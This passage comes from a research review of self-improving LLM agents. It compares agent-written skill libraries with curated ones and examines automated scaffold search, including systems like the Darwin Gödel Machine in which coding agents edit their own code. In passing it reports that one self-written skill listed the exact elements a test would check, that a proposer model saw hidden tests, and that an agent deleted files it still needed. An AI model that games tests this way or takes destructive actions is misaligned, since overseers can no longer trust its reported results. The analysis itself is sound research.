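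The comparison system needs everything the agent has except the library, including the same budget. Guan and colleagues tested two models in three subjects. The models scored 0.469 on average when they started every task afresh, 0.582 when they kept a skill library, and 0.585 when they kept only their past work and the feedback on it. Without that third version, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the library. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) reports a similar problem with a computer-use agent, which in one set of runs was well ahead of its comparison system while its library was still empty.

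Usage logs can't show what an individual skill contributes either. If an agent opens a debugging skill mainly for difficult bugs, its success rate with the skill may be lower than without it, even if the skill helps every time. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by randomly hiding some of the retrieved skills during training. Whether a task gets a retrieved skill is then random, so a difference in results is much more likely to come from the skill than from task difficulty.

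*Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) compares runs of the same task with and without a skill to teach an agent when to load one. The agent succeeded about as often as a strong comparison system while loading skills far less often, so a high reuse count may partly reflect loading skills that an agent did not need.

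## Whether skills written by agents help

An agent can reuse its skills constantly without benefiting from them, as Codex did in SkillFlow.

Results from 2026 on self-generated skills appear to conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from when the skills were written. In SkillsBench, three agents did worse with skills they had written before attempting the task than with no skills. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write skills from records of earlier attempts. Those skills raised scores in 75% of the combinations tested and lowered them in 25%.

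### Skills written before any attempt

Li and colleagues split each SkillsBench task between two sessions. In the first, an agent received the task, its software environment and a single skill, Anthropic's guide to writing skills, and had to write skills for this type of task without solving the task itself. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills and none of the first agent's reasoning. The table shows pass rates in percent, with the change from no skills in brackets. Curated skills raised the same three pass rates by 18 to 25 points.

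| Model and scaffold | No skills | Self-generated skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 (−8.1) |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 (−11.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 (−11.5) |

An earlier version of SkillsBench reported an average loss of only 1.3 points, so the size of the loss is much less certain than the lack of a gain. Still, chance is unlikely to explain three drops this large. The self-generated results are missing a few runs, but counting them all as passes would raise the scores by only about 1 point for Claude Code and Codex and 3 for Gemini CLI. Claude Code also had a higher reasoning setting with self-generated skills than without skills, which should have helped it.

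Li and colleagues read twelve transcripts with extreme results and found three main causes:

- **Agents didn't open the skills.** In 10 of 12 transcripts from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned them.
- **Writing got in the way of the task.** In Claude Code, both sessions ran one after the other in the same trial. On a task that involved converting a 3D scene to another file format, the first agent produced a correct file and checked it. It left the file in a temporary folder, as its instructions were not to solve the task, and the trial ended while it was still writing the skill.
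- **The skills contained confident mistakes.** For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the skill claimed that the measurements were in millimetres and converted them by a factor of 1,000. The second agent ran the skill's script without questioning it, and its answer was wrong by three orders of magnitude although every other step was right. The curated skill warned against exactly this assumption.

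The millimetre example is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept that reading too. The explanation as a whole also doesn't account for the 11-point drop, since an unopened skill can't help an agent but shouldn't lower its score that much either. Codex and Gemini CLI also used skills that an agent had written in advance, so writing them could not have taken time from the task. Perhaps their agents opened the skills more often in the runs that nobody audited, or something else differed between the two sets of runs, but we can't tell which from twelve transcripts chosen for their extreme results.

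The clearest success in the audit is weak evidence that self-generated skills help. On a task about fixing a web page whose layout kept shifting, Claude Code passed with its own skill and failed with the curated one. But its own skill named the faulty components and listed every page element that the test would check, so it gave the answers for that page rather than a procedure for repairing other pages.

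Agents may gain nothing from their skills even when they load them. In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) gave nine models investment tasks, such as choosing a portfolio, estimating losses in a market crash and extracting figures from company filings. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1. In the self-generated condition, an agent had to write one to three skills, load them and then answer, all in one session. Agents loaded their skills in 97.7% of these sessions, excluding those of one model that scored zero on everything.

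The agents scored 0.371 on average with skills and 0.366 without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.002 to 0.011, so any overall benefit was tiny. Median token use doubled with skills, from about 20,000 to 40,000. Scores clearly improved only in risk management, by 0.034.

Curated skills raised the average to 0.528. But the curated packages also contained tested programs for calculating portfolios and risks, which agents in the other conditions didn't have. Part of the gain came from this software, so the comparison overstates how much human know-how helped.

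An agent that writes a skill from the task description alone has little to draw on besides its weights, so it might do better with a new source of information. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with SkillGenBench, which has models write skills from code repositories and long documents. They compared five methods of writing skills, each with six models as the writer, on 187 tasks. One model, MiniMax-2.5, used all the skills and had three tries at each task.

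Without skills, MiniMax-2.5 solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. With skills, the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8% to 14.4% on repository tasks and from 21.4% to 25.0% on document tasks. Only SkillSeekers, a tool that converts documentation and repositories into skills, beat the no-skill score on both kinds of task, by less than two points each time. Skills raised the score in 23 of the 60 combinations of method, writer and kind of task. Zhou and colleagues put the margin of error for a single overall score at about 5 points either way, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

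In repository tasks, 53% of the classified failures came from missing dependencies or other problems when the code ran. In tasks based on code documentation, 85% came from a wrong interface or data format. Attempting the task would have exposed many of these errors, but an agent that writes a skill after only reading the source may not notice them.

Zhou and colleagues also compared writers that knew the task with writers that had to write a general library before seeing any tasks. For the two writer models they tested, the general libraries usually did worse than the task-specific skills, and some did worse than no skill at all. A library that helps with unforeseen tasks would better support the environment view, but it was also harder to write.

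### Skills written from past attempts

Huang and colleagues let models learn from experience first. Their procedure has three stages:

1. A model attempts half of the tasks in a domain, and the researchers keep the records of its successes and failures.
2. A writer, which may be the same model or another one, notes up to three patterns from each record. It merges the notes in groups of ten until one set remains and turns that set into a skill of at most 3,000 characters.
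3. The original model attempts the other half of the tasks with the skill in its instructions. It can't overlook the skill, as many of the audited SkillsBench agents did.

Write E for the writer (the "extractor"), M for the model that uses the skill (the "target") and D for the domain. The gain is the change in the target's score:

Δ(E, M, D) = score of M with E's skill − score of M without a skill

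The researchers average these gains in two ways. *Extraction efficacy* measures how much a writer's skills help across the six targets:

EE(E, D) = (1/6) × the sum of Δ(E, M, D) over all six targets M

*Target evolvability* measures how much one target gains across the five writers:

TE(M, D) = (1/5) × the sum of Δ(E, M, D) over all five writers E

On spreadsheets, for example, the five writers' skills raised GPT-5.4's score by 4.33, 9.00, 14.00, 14.66 and 6.33 points. Its target evolvability there was the mean of these gains, 9.66 points.

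With five writers, six targets and five domains, there are 150 combinations. The average gain across all of them was about 2.3 points.

| Domain | Average gain in points | Combinations with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 0.5 | 14 of 30 |
| Spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench) | 3.6 | 4 of 30 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 2.1 | 4 of 30 |
| Web search (SEAL-0) | 2.3 | 10 of 30 |
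| Calls to software tools (BFCL-v4) | 2.9 | 5 of 30 |

So the benefits behind the 75% figure could be quite small. Skills did the most harm on ALFWorld, with losses in 47% of combinations, but even there GPT-5.4 gained from every writer's skill. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the two Qwen models had most of the losses.

The mix of successes and failures in the records also matters. Huang and colleagues built sets of records with different shares of successes and had the same model write a skill from each set. Sets with only failures produced the worst skills. Mostly successful sets worked better for software bugs, but sets with mostly failures worked best for household tasks, perhaps because failed attempts show which actions the simulation rejects.

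A small retest casts some doubt on these gains. When the researchers tried SpreadsheetBench skills in Claude Code and Codex instead of their own simple scaffold, the average gain across 12 combinations was only 0.4 points, with results ranging from −5.5 to +4.0. A short skill may add less to products that already have their own instructions and tools, though some of the models also differed from those in the main experiment.

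Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *MUSE-Autoskill*, where they tested agents on 75 SkillsBench tasks. Each agent first tried a task without skills. If that attempt produced a usable record, the agent wrote a skill from it, then tried the same task five more times with the skill. All the agents ran on GPT-5.5. Scores rose from 46.95% to 53.42% for MUSE-Autoskill, the researchers' own agent, from 44.80% to 47.52% for Codex, and from 42.43% to 44.27% for Claude Code.

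MUSE-Autoskill wrote skills for only 47 of the 75 tasks, and Lin and colleagues count the other 28 as zero. On those 47, it scored 74.9% without skills, 81.2% with curated skills and 85.2% with its own. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is getting a usable skill for more tasks.

But the agent had also scored zero on those 28 tasks without skills. Its average of 74.92% on the other 47 tasks comes to 46.95% over all 75, which is its entire score without skills. Its own skills therefore made it more reliable on tasks where it already had some success, but did not help it solve any task it could not solve without them. With curated skills, it did solve some of those tasks, averaging about 24% on the 28 by the same arithmetic.

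The gain on the 47 tasks may also be larger than the skills would produce on new tasks, because the agent wrote each skill from a successful run and reused it on the same task. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this. They inspected all 50 skill packages and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, folder paths or ranges of numbers from the original run. On SkillLearnBench, another benchmark, MUSE-Autoskill solved 48 of 100 cases with its own skills and 43 without. With only one run per case, that difference could easily be due to chance.

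A single record can greatly change an agent's success rate, as two of the control tasks show. For a car's cruise control, the agent's skill stored the right equation, tuning advice and the required file format, and the success rate rose from 40% to 100%. For a heating system, the skill stored a calibration method that had worked once. New runs had different measurement noise, and the success rate fell from 80% to 20%.

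### Testing a skill before keeping it

Reading the heating skill would probably not have revealed the problem. Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 could recognize the better of two skills from their text, using 151 pairs in which both skills were written for the same target and domain. It picked the better skill 46.4% of the time, slightly below chance, and only 15.8% of the time when the skills' gains differed by at least 5 points.

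Layout didn't explain the difference. The researchers rewrote a skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and plain prose, and found no detectable effect on any of the six models, while changing the writer had a clear effect on five of them. SkillGenBench also found a mismatch between form and usefulness. Zhou and colleagues used automatic checks to score how complete and well grounded the skills were, and SkillSeekers scored lowest overall of the five methods despite having the best results on the tasks.

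Better criteria may help models choose and write skills. Huang and colleagues compared skills with very different results and identified three useful qualities: explaining why agents fail, giving specific steps, and forbidding particular harmful actions. With these criteria, GPT-5.4 picked the better skill in 73.8% of the pairs. That figure is probably too high, because the criteria came from the same set of results. But when the researchers gave the criteria to the models that write skills, scores rose in all nine combinations they tried, by 1.55 points on average. A generic list of qualities such as clarity and completeness lowered scores by 0.59 points.

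EvoSkill doesn't rely on the text at all. As Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill*, describe it, the system improves an agent's skills in a loop:

1. The agent attempts some training questions.
2. A second agent compares its failures with the correct answers and proposes a new skill or a change to an old one.
3. A third agent writes the skill.
4. The system tries the new version of the agent on separate validation questions. It keeps a short list of the best versions, and once the list is full, a new version must beat the weakest one to get in.

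At the end, the system returns the version with the highest validation score. The researchers then test it on questions that were not used in the process.

Alzubi and colleagues used Claude Code with Opus 4.5. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury publications, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.8% when the agent learned from 24 questions. Merging the skills from several runs raised accuracy to 67.9%. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting or misleading results, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

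The tests inside the loop were small. OfficeQA had 17 validation questions, so one answer could change a version's score by about 6 points. The researchers ran each OfficeQA configuration only once. The score after learning from 36 questions was 64.5%, lower than after learning from 24. The drop may be due to overfitting or luck.

The skills were plausible general advice. One was to check that the agent had read the right cell, measure and time period in a table. Another was to try other interpretations of a question and consult several sources before giving up on a search. The researchers copied this search skill unchanged to BrowseComp, another test of web research, and accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%. That is about seven more correct answers out of 128, so the result is only suggestive.

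SkillGenBench tested five methods, including EvoSkill, which on average did no better than using no skill (10.8% on repositories and 23.2% on documents). A likely reason is that skill-writing methods in SkillGenBench never see the tests, so EvoSkill couldn't use them to decide what to keep. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues wrote a reference skill for each task while building the benchmark and revised it repeatedly using test results. They accepted a task only if this skill solved it, so every task had a working skill, even though the five methods usually failed on these tasks.

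Huang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much testing could add. Using a perfect test to discard every harmful skill would have raised the average gain across the 150 combinations from 2.3 points to only 2.8. Using it to choose the best of the five writers' skills for each target and domain would have raised the average to 5.0. These are upper limits, because both calculations select skills using the same scores that measure the gain. But they suggest that a test is more useful for choosing among several candidates than for rejecting bad skills one at a time.

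MUSE-Autoskill also checks skills before storing them, and it runs software tests when a skill includes them. But only 8% of its skill packages contained tests. The others had to pass weaker checks, such as whether the procedure ran or agreed with the record it came from, and the heating skill passed them.

### Good solvers and good writers

The best model at a task is not always the best at writing a skill for it. Of the six models Huang and colleagues tested on spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 scored highest without skills, at 37.2%, but the skills it wrote gave the smallest average gain, 1.7 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, wrote the most useful skills, with an average gain of 5.9 points, though it scored only 25.0% on its own. GPT-5.4 gained 14.7 points from Flash-Lite's skill and 4.3 from its own.

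A good solver may leave out steps that seem too obvious, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. Writing requires some minimum ability. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, couldn't follow the writing procedure reliably, so the researchers used it only as a target.

Whether the writer and the user were the same model made little difference overall. For the five models that both wrote and used skills, the average gain was 2.4 points from their own skills and 2.6 from skills that other models wrote using the same records. So something other than self-generation made the SkillsBench skills fail, and a skill doesn't seem to need wording that suits the model that wrote it.

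The model using a skill mattered much more, but target evolvability is an imperfect measure of this. Each target received skills based on records of its own attempts, so a low value could mean that the records contained little to learn from or that the model was bad at following advice. To separate these explanations, Huang and colleagues gave all six models the same spreadsheet skills. A skill written from GPT-5.4's attempts helped every model, but the gain ranged from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. A skill written from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts helped some models but lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points. GPT-5.4-mini wrote both skills, so the difference came from the records.

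The transcripts suggest why the effects vary. After reading a skill, GPT-5.4 more often calculated a value in Python and wrote the result into the spreadsheet, instead of leaving a formula that the test might not evaluate properly. The researchers describe this as choosing a more reliable method, not as a new ability. Qwen3.5-9B switched to a more careful way of editing workbooks, which preserved their structure but required more complicated code. It made more mistakes in that code and sometimes scored lower.

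Moving skills between scaffolds gives similarly uneven results. Lin and colleagues gave skills from three agents to a fourth, Hermes. Hermes scored 37.2% without skills, 48.0% with curated skills and 51.9% with MUSE-Autoskill's. Claude Code's skills raised its score to 46.0%. Codex's skills left it at 37.0%, although they had helped Codex a little and covered as many tasks as MUSE-Autoskill's. All four agents ran on GPT-5.5, so the test shows that skills can transfer between scaffolds but not whether they can transfer between models.

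### Comparing the designs

The six studies differ in when the agent wrote the skill, whether the skill was tested before the final evaluation, who used it and on which tasks. The last column gives the change in percentage points compared with using no skills, with FinSkillBench's scores multiplied by 100.

| Study | Basis for the skill | Test before use | Writer and user | Evaluation tasks | Change |
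|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Task and its environment | None | Same model | The same task | −11.5 to −8.1 |
| Bek and colleagues | Task description | None | Same model | The same task | +0.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Repositories and documents | No access to the benchmark's tests | Different models | One known task, or several unknown ones | −3.0 to +1.6 (method averages) |
| Huang and colleagues | Many past attempts | None | Both arrangements | Many new tasks in the same domain | +2.3 on average |
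| Lin and colleagues | One past attempt | Software tests or weaker checks | Same model | The same task | +1.8 to +6.5 |
| Alzubi and colleagues | Failures and correct answers | Validation questions | Same model | Many new questions | +7.3 and +12.1 |

The results match best with when the skills were written. All three studies in which models wrote from experience found average gains, while the three in which they wrote before an attempt found losses or very little change. The weights view explains the lack of gains in the second group quite well, because a model that writes down what it already knows gives itself nothing new. It explains the losses in SkillsBench less well, since notes on what the model could work out anyway should use extra tokens but not lead to fewer correct answers. But a wrong skill can make an agent abandon a method that would have worked.

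The gains after an attempt favour the environment view, at least when the skill records something the model had to discover, such as an action that a simulation rejects. But they don't show that the skills add abilities. MUSE-Autoskill's skills helped only on tasks where it already had some success, and GPT-5.4 seems to have gained by choosing a method it already knew. Both results are compatible with the weights view.

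The largest gains came with tested skills, but no study compares tested and untested skills with everything else held fixed. EvoSkill's proposer also saw the correct answers, so its skills could draw on information that the skill writers in Huang and colleagues' study may not have had. If testing does help, that supports the environment view, because the test results come from outside the weights. It gives less support to the stronger claim that agents can build a good environment alone, since people supplied the questions and answers EvoSkill learned from.

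The comparison of writers and users mostly supports the pairing view. A model gained about as much from other models' skills as from its own, so a file's content matters more than which model wrote it. But the same file added 1.8 points to one model's score and 9.5 to another's, and a file that helped some models made GPT-5.4 perform worse.

Whether an evaluation uses one task or many affects what it can show about how far a gain extends, but it can't explain why some studies found gains and others found losses. SkillsBench found its losses when agents reused a skill on the task it was written for, which should be the easiest case. EvoSkill's gains on new questions support the environment view more strongly than MUSE-Autoskill's gains on repeated tasks, because an accumulating library is useful only if it helps with later work.

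Two of the studies tested Codex with GPT-5.5 on mostly the same tasks, which is the closest they come to a direct test of timing. Codex lost 11.3 points when it wrote skills before attempting a task and gained 2.7 when it wrote them afterwards. But the studies differed in more than timing, because Lin and colleagues' agents wrote skills only when they had a usable record, while Li and colleagues' agents had to write one whether or not they had anything useful to record. To isolate timing, researchers would need to have the same agent write skills for the same tasks before and after an attempt, and make sure it opened them both times.

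## Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

EvoSkill writes a skill, tests it and keeps it if it scores well. Several systems do the same with the whole scaffold, where one change can affect every task. The scaffolds they find often help models that weren't used in the search, but the gains vary widely. One scaffold, evolved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the score of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 40 percentage points and that of OpenAI's o3-mini by 10.

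### Searching with a fixed model

In automated scaffold design, the weights stay the same while a search looks for the program around the model that gets the best results. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write the goal as

H* = argmax_H E[r(τ, x)]

Here x is a task, τ is the record of the model's attempt at x inside the scaffold H, and r is the score for that attempt. H* is the scaffold with the highest average score over the tasks.

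No formula gives H*, so the search proceeds by trial and error:

1. A model, the *proposer*, writes a new scaffold or edits an old one, usually after looking at earlier attempts.
2. The new scaffold runs on a set of tasks, sometimes with a cheaper model inside it.
3. A program scores the results.
4. The search stores the scaffold with its score or discards it, then returns to step 1.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls this loop "sample-evaluate-iterate". If no candidate beats the original scaffold, the search can return the original, as *HERO* (2026) does in experiments on database queries and coding.

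A higher score doesn't always mean a better design. A scaffold may suit only the tasks used in the search, or it may make more attempts at each question than the scaffold it replaced.

### Writing new agents from an archive

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used GPT-4o to propose scaffolds and the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the model inside each one. They supplied fewer than 100 lines of Python for calling a model and formatting prompts. To create an agent, GPT-4o only had to write one function that takes a task and returns an answer.

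The search starts with an archive of agents designed by people, including one that reasons step by step, one that combines several answers into one, and one that has copies of the model debate. In each round, GPT-4o reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes the code, then revises it twice. The new agent attempts a set of validation questions, and if errors stop it from running, GPT-4o has up to five attempts to fix them. The search then adds the agent and its score to the archive, keeping even poor agents because later ones may reuse parts of them.

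Hu and colleagues ran 30 rounds for each of four kinds of question and tested the resulting agents on separate questions. The table compares these agents with the best of seven hand-designed ones and with a method that rewrites only the prompt. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for reading, which uses an F1 score (out of 100) that measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Questions | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt rewriting only | Search from hand-designed agents | Search from an empty archive |
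|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

Each search cost about $300. The gains in reading and mathematics are large, but the 3-point gain in science is within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for the science questions, while its mistakes in reading and mathematics were often slips that a good scaffold can catch. The weights view predicts this pattern, because a scaffold that only arranges calls to a model can't supply a fact the model never learned.

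In mathematics, the search scored 14 points higher without the human designs. Those designs may have narrowed what GPT-4o tried, as Hu and colleagues suspect, or the results of a search of only 30 rounds may depend heavily on luck.

They also ran 25 rounds on easy puzzles from ARC, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, for about $500. An agent sees examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and must write code for the rule. With GPT-3.5, the best discovered agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles and the best hand-designed one solved 8.0%, but the confidence intervals overlap.

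Extra sampling may explain much of this gain. The winning agent writes five solutions and keeps those that work on at least one example. For each of these, it collects one general review and three from "experts" on efficiency, readability and simplicity, then revises the code three times. Another call produces the final answer. This can take up to 41 model calls, while the best-scoring hand-designed agent starts from only five answers.

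Hu and colleagues credit the agent's elaborate feedback for its performance, but the printed code casts doubt on this. A step that is supposed to organize the reviews splits them into separate words, deletes repeated words and joins the rest in arbitrary order. GPT-3.5 received these scrambled words instead of the reviews when it revised its code. The agent still had the best score, so repeated attempts and checks against the examples probably explain most of its performance.

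The parts of these agents are also familiar. GPT-4o had instructions to take ideas from research papers, and its archive already contained votes, debates and self-criticism. By the third round, it had designed an agent that generates several solutions, revises them and chooses one. It added different kinds of feedback in rounds 5, 11 and 12. Recombining known parts can still be useful, but a defender of the weights view can say that GPT-4o mostly wrote down designs it had learned in training, and that the search showed which of them suited GPT-3.5.

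### Agents that edit their own code

GPT-4o's scaffold never changes in that search. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents edit the code they use to solve tasks. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark.

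The starting agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could show a whole file or overwrite it, but could not change a single line. The system then repeated this cycle 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
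4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Parents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance of selection. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n working offspring, its weight in the draw is

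w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks has a selection weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05, so the search still sometimes returns to weak agents. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. On Polyglot, the agents used o3-mini to attempt the tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the best agent from each version of the system.

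| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Only the latest working agent can be a parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Only the best agent can be a parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |

The archive of earlier agents matters most, since the search made almost no progress when it could build only on the latest agent. Self-editing matters less, since the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points when the unchanged starting agent made every edit, compared with 30 for the full system. But the agents seem to have become better at editing, because 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made the edits.

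A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. At Zhang and colleagues' prices, the same money would pay for almost 3,800 attempts at SWE-bench tasks. If a company then used the agent for 10,000 tasks, the search would add $2.20 to the cost of each. The version without self-editing and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each, so part of the full system's lead may come from its bigger budget.

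The search improved the editing tool so that it could show selected lines and replace text without rewriting the whole file. It also added a check that rejects a solution if it is empty or changes only test files. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. This is extra sampling again, and the starting agent did not get the same number of attempts in any of the comparisons. The editing tool is a more convincing improvement, although the starting agent could already print selected lines with a command, and its command tool's description included instructions for doing so.

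Zhang and colleagues used the same SWE-bench tasks for the search and the final score, and o1 saw the hidden tests when it diagnosed failures. The researchers found no answers written into the agents' code, but seeing the tests could still have influenced which improvements o1 proposed. The Polyglot results suggest how much a search can overfit. The starting agent scored about 14% on both the 50 tasks used in the search and the full benchmark. The best agent scored 38.0% on the search tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

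### Giving the proposer the full record

Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness saves every candidate's code, scores and *traces*, the complete records of prompts, commands and outputs, in a folder that the proposer, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, can read. By contrast, GPT-4o was given only the code and scores of earlier agents, and o1 was given the log of one failed task. The proposer searches the folder as a programmer would, because one evaluation can produce 10 million tokens, far more than fits in a context window. In one run, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal, including about as many traces as code files. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours.

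Lee and colleagues tested how much the traces help on a classification task. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, receives labelled examples one at a time and must then label new cases, for example by naming the criminal charge that fits a description. The scaffold decides which examples to store and show. The table gives the accuracy of the candidate scaffolds on the questions used in the search.

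| What the proposer could read | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

When the researchers generated independent rewrites of a starting scaffold, the best reached 44.2%. A search that used only code and scores therefore did no better than one that made no use of earlier candidates. The proposer can see from the traces why a scaffold failed, information that its weights can't contain. This is some of the strongest support for the environment view in the work on scaffolds, though the traces help only a proposer that can interpret them.

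On separate test questions, the chosen scaffold scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed one. About 70% of that lead came from the legal dataset, and ACE was slightly better on a chemistry dataset. Extra sampling can't explain the lead, because the chosen scaffold makes a single call. It also adds fewer tokens to the prompt, 11,400 compared with 50,800 for ACE. The chosen scaffold's prompt lists every possible label with one relevant example of each, then puts similar cases with different labels side by side.

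Lee and colleagues' log of a search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows how the proposer responded to failed changes. The search started from Terminus-KIRA, a scaffold that people had already tuned for this benchmark and that scored 64.4% in this search. The first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt, and scored 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, the proposer identified the new prompt as a common factor. The prompt told the agent to clean up, which led it to delete files it still needed. Restoring the old prompt raised the score to 63.3%. After three more failures, the proposer stopped changing how the agent worked and added about 80 lines to the scaffold to list the available files, programming languages and package managers before the agent's first step. This saved the agent a few turns of exploration and gave the best result of the run.

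The final scaffold solved 76.4% of the tasks with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it solved 37.6%, compared with 33.7%. The lead with Opus is about one and a half tasks out of 89, and Lee and colleagues searched for the scaffold and tested it on the same tasks. They checked the code for details copied from particular tasks, but that check can't detect a general choice that happens to suit these 89. The gain over Terminus-KIRA is therefore weak evidence of a better scaffold.

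### Giving the scaffold to another model

Zhang and colleagues tested their best scaffolds with models they had not used to solve tasks during the search. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved with the starting scaffold and with the evolved one.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
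| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | 1.2 |

On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold reversed the order of the three models. Their scores in the starting scaffold were so close that the order there may be luck, but the 26-point gap between Claude 3.7 and o3-mini in the evolved scaffold is not. The pairing view predicts such differences.

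Claude 3.7 also gained more than the older Claude 3.5, although on the argument from absorption, newer models should need scaffolds less. But the starting scaffold was unusually poor. OpenHands, with the same Claude 3.5, solved 51.0% of these tasks, so the search raised a crude scaffold to roughly the level people had already reached. It seems likely that Claude 3.7 could always fix most of these bugs and that the crude tools were holding it back, and a defender of the weights view would agree. The result still supports the environment view's claim that agents can build something of lasting use, because agents running on an older model wrote the improvements.

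The Polyglot scaffold raised the Claude models' scores by little more than a point, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless present this as further evidence that their improvements generalize across models. The search may have fixed problems that only o3-mini had. Claude 3.5 scored higher in the starting scaffold than o3-mini did in the evolved one.

Hu and colleagues' ARC agents also had uneven effects. The researchers took the three agents with the best test scores on GPT-3.5 and tested them with three other models. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with the best hand-designed agent for each model in the first row.

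| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed agent | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

Structured Feedback and Ensemble, the agent that makes up to 41 calls, was the best for GPT-3.5 but no better than a hand-designed agent for either Claude model. Dynamic Memory and Refinement was the weakest of the three on GPT-3.5 but clearly the best on GPT-4o and Sonnet. Hu and colleagues think that GPT-3.5 is poor at judging its own answers and needs elaborate feedback, while stronger models do better with simple feedback and more revision. If so, searching with a cheap model can select a scaffold that is wrong for an expensive one.

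Lee and colleagues found smaller but more consistent gains in mathematics. Meta-Harness searched for a program that chooses worked examples from more than 500,000 solved problems to show a model. The program it found sorts each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else, and uses a different rule to choose examples for each category. For geometry, it shows one hard reference problem and the two closest matches.

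On 200 new olympiad-level problems, this program raised the average accuracy of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%. Lee and colleagues describe all five as held out from the search that found the program, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose it. The other four gained about 5 points on average, with gains ranging from 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini to 8.7 for GPT-5.4-nano. Most of the gain doesn't depend on the discovered rules, because an existing method designed by people, an ordinary keyword search for similar problems, reached 37.5%, only 1.3 points less than the program.

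### Giving the scaffold other tasks

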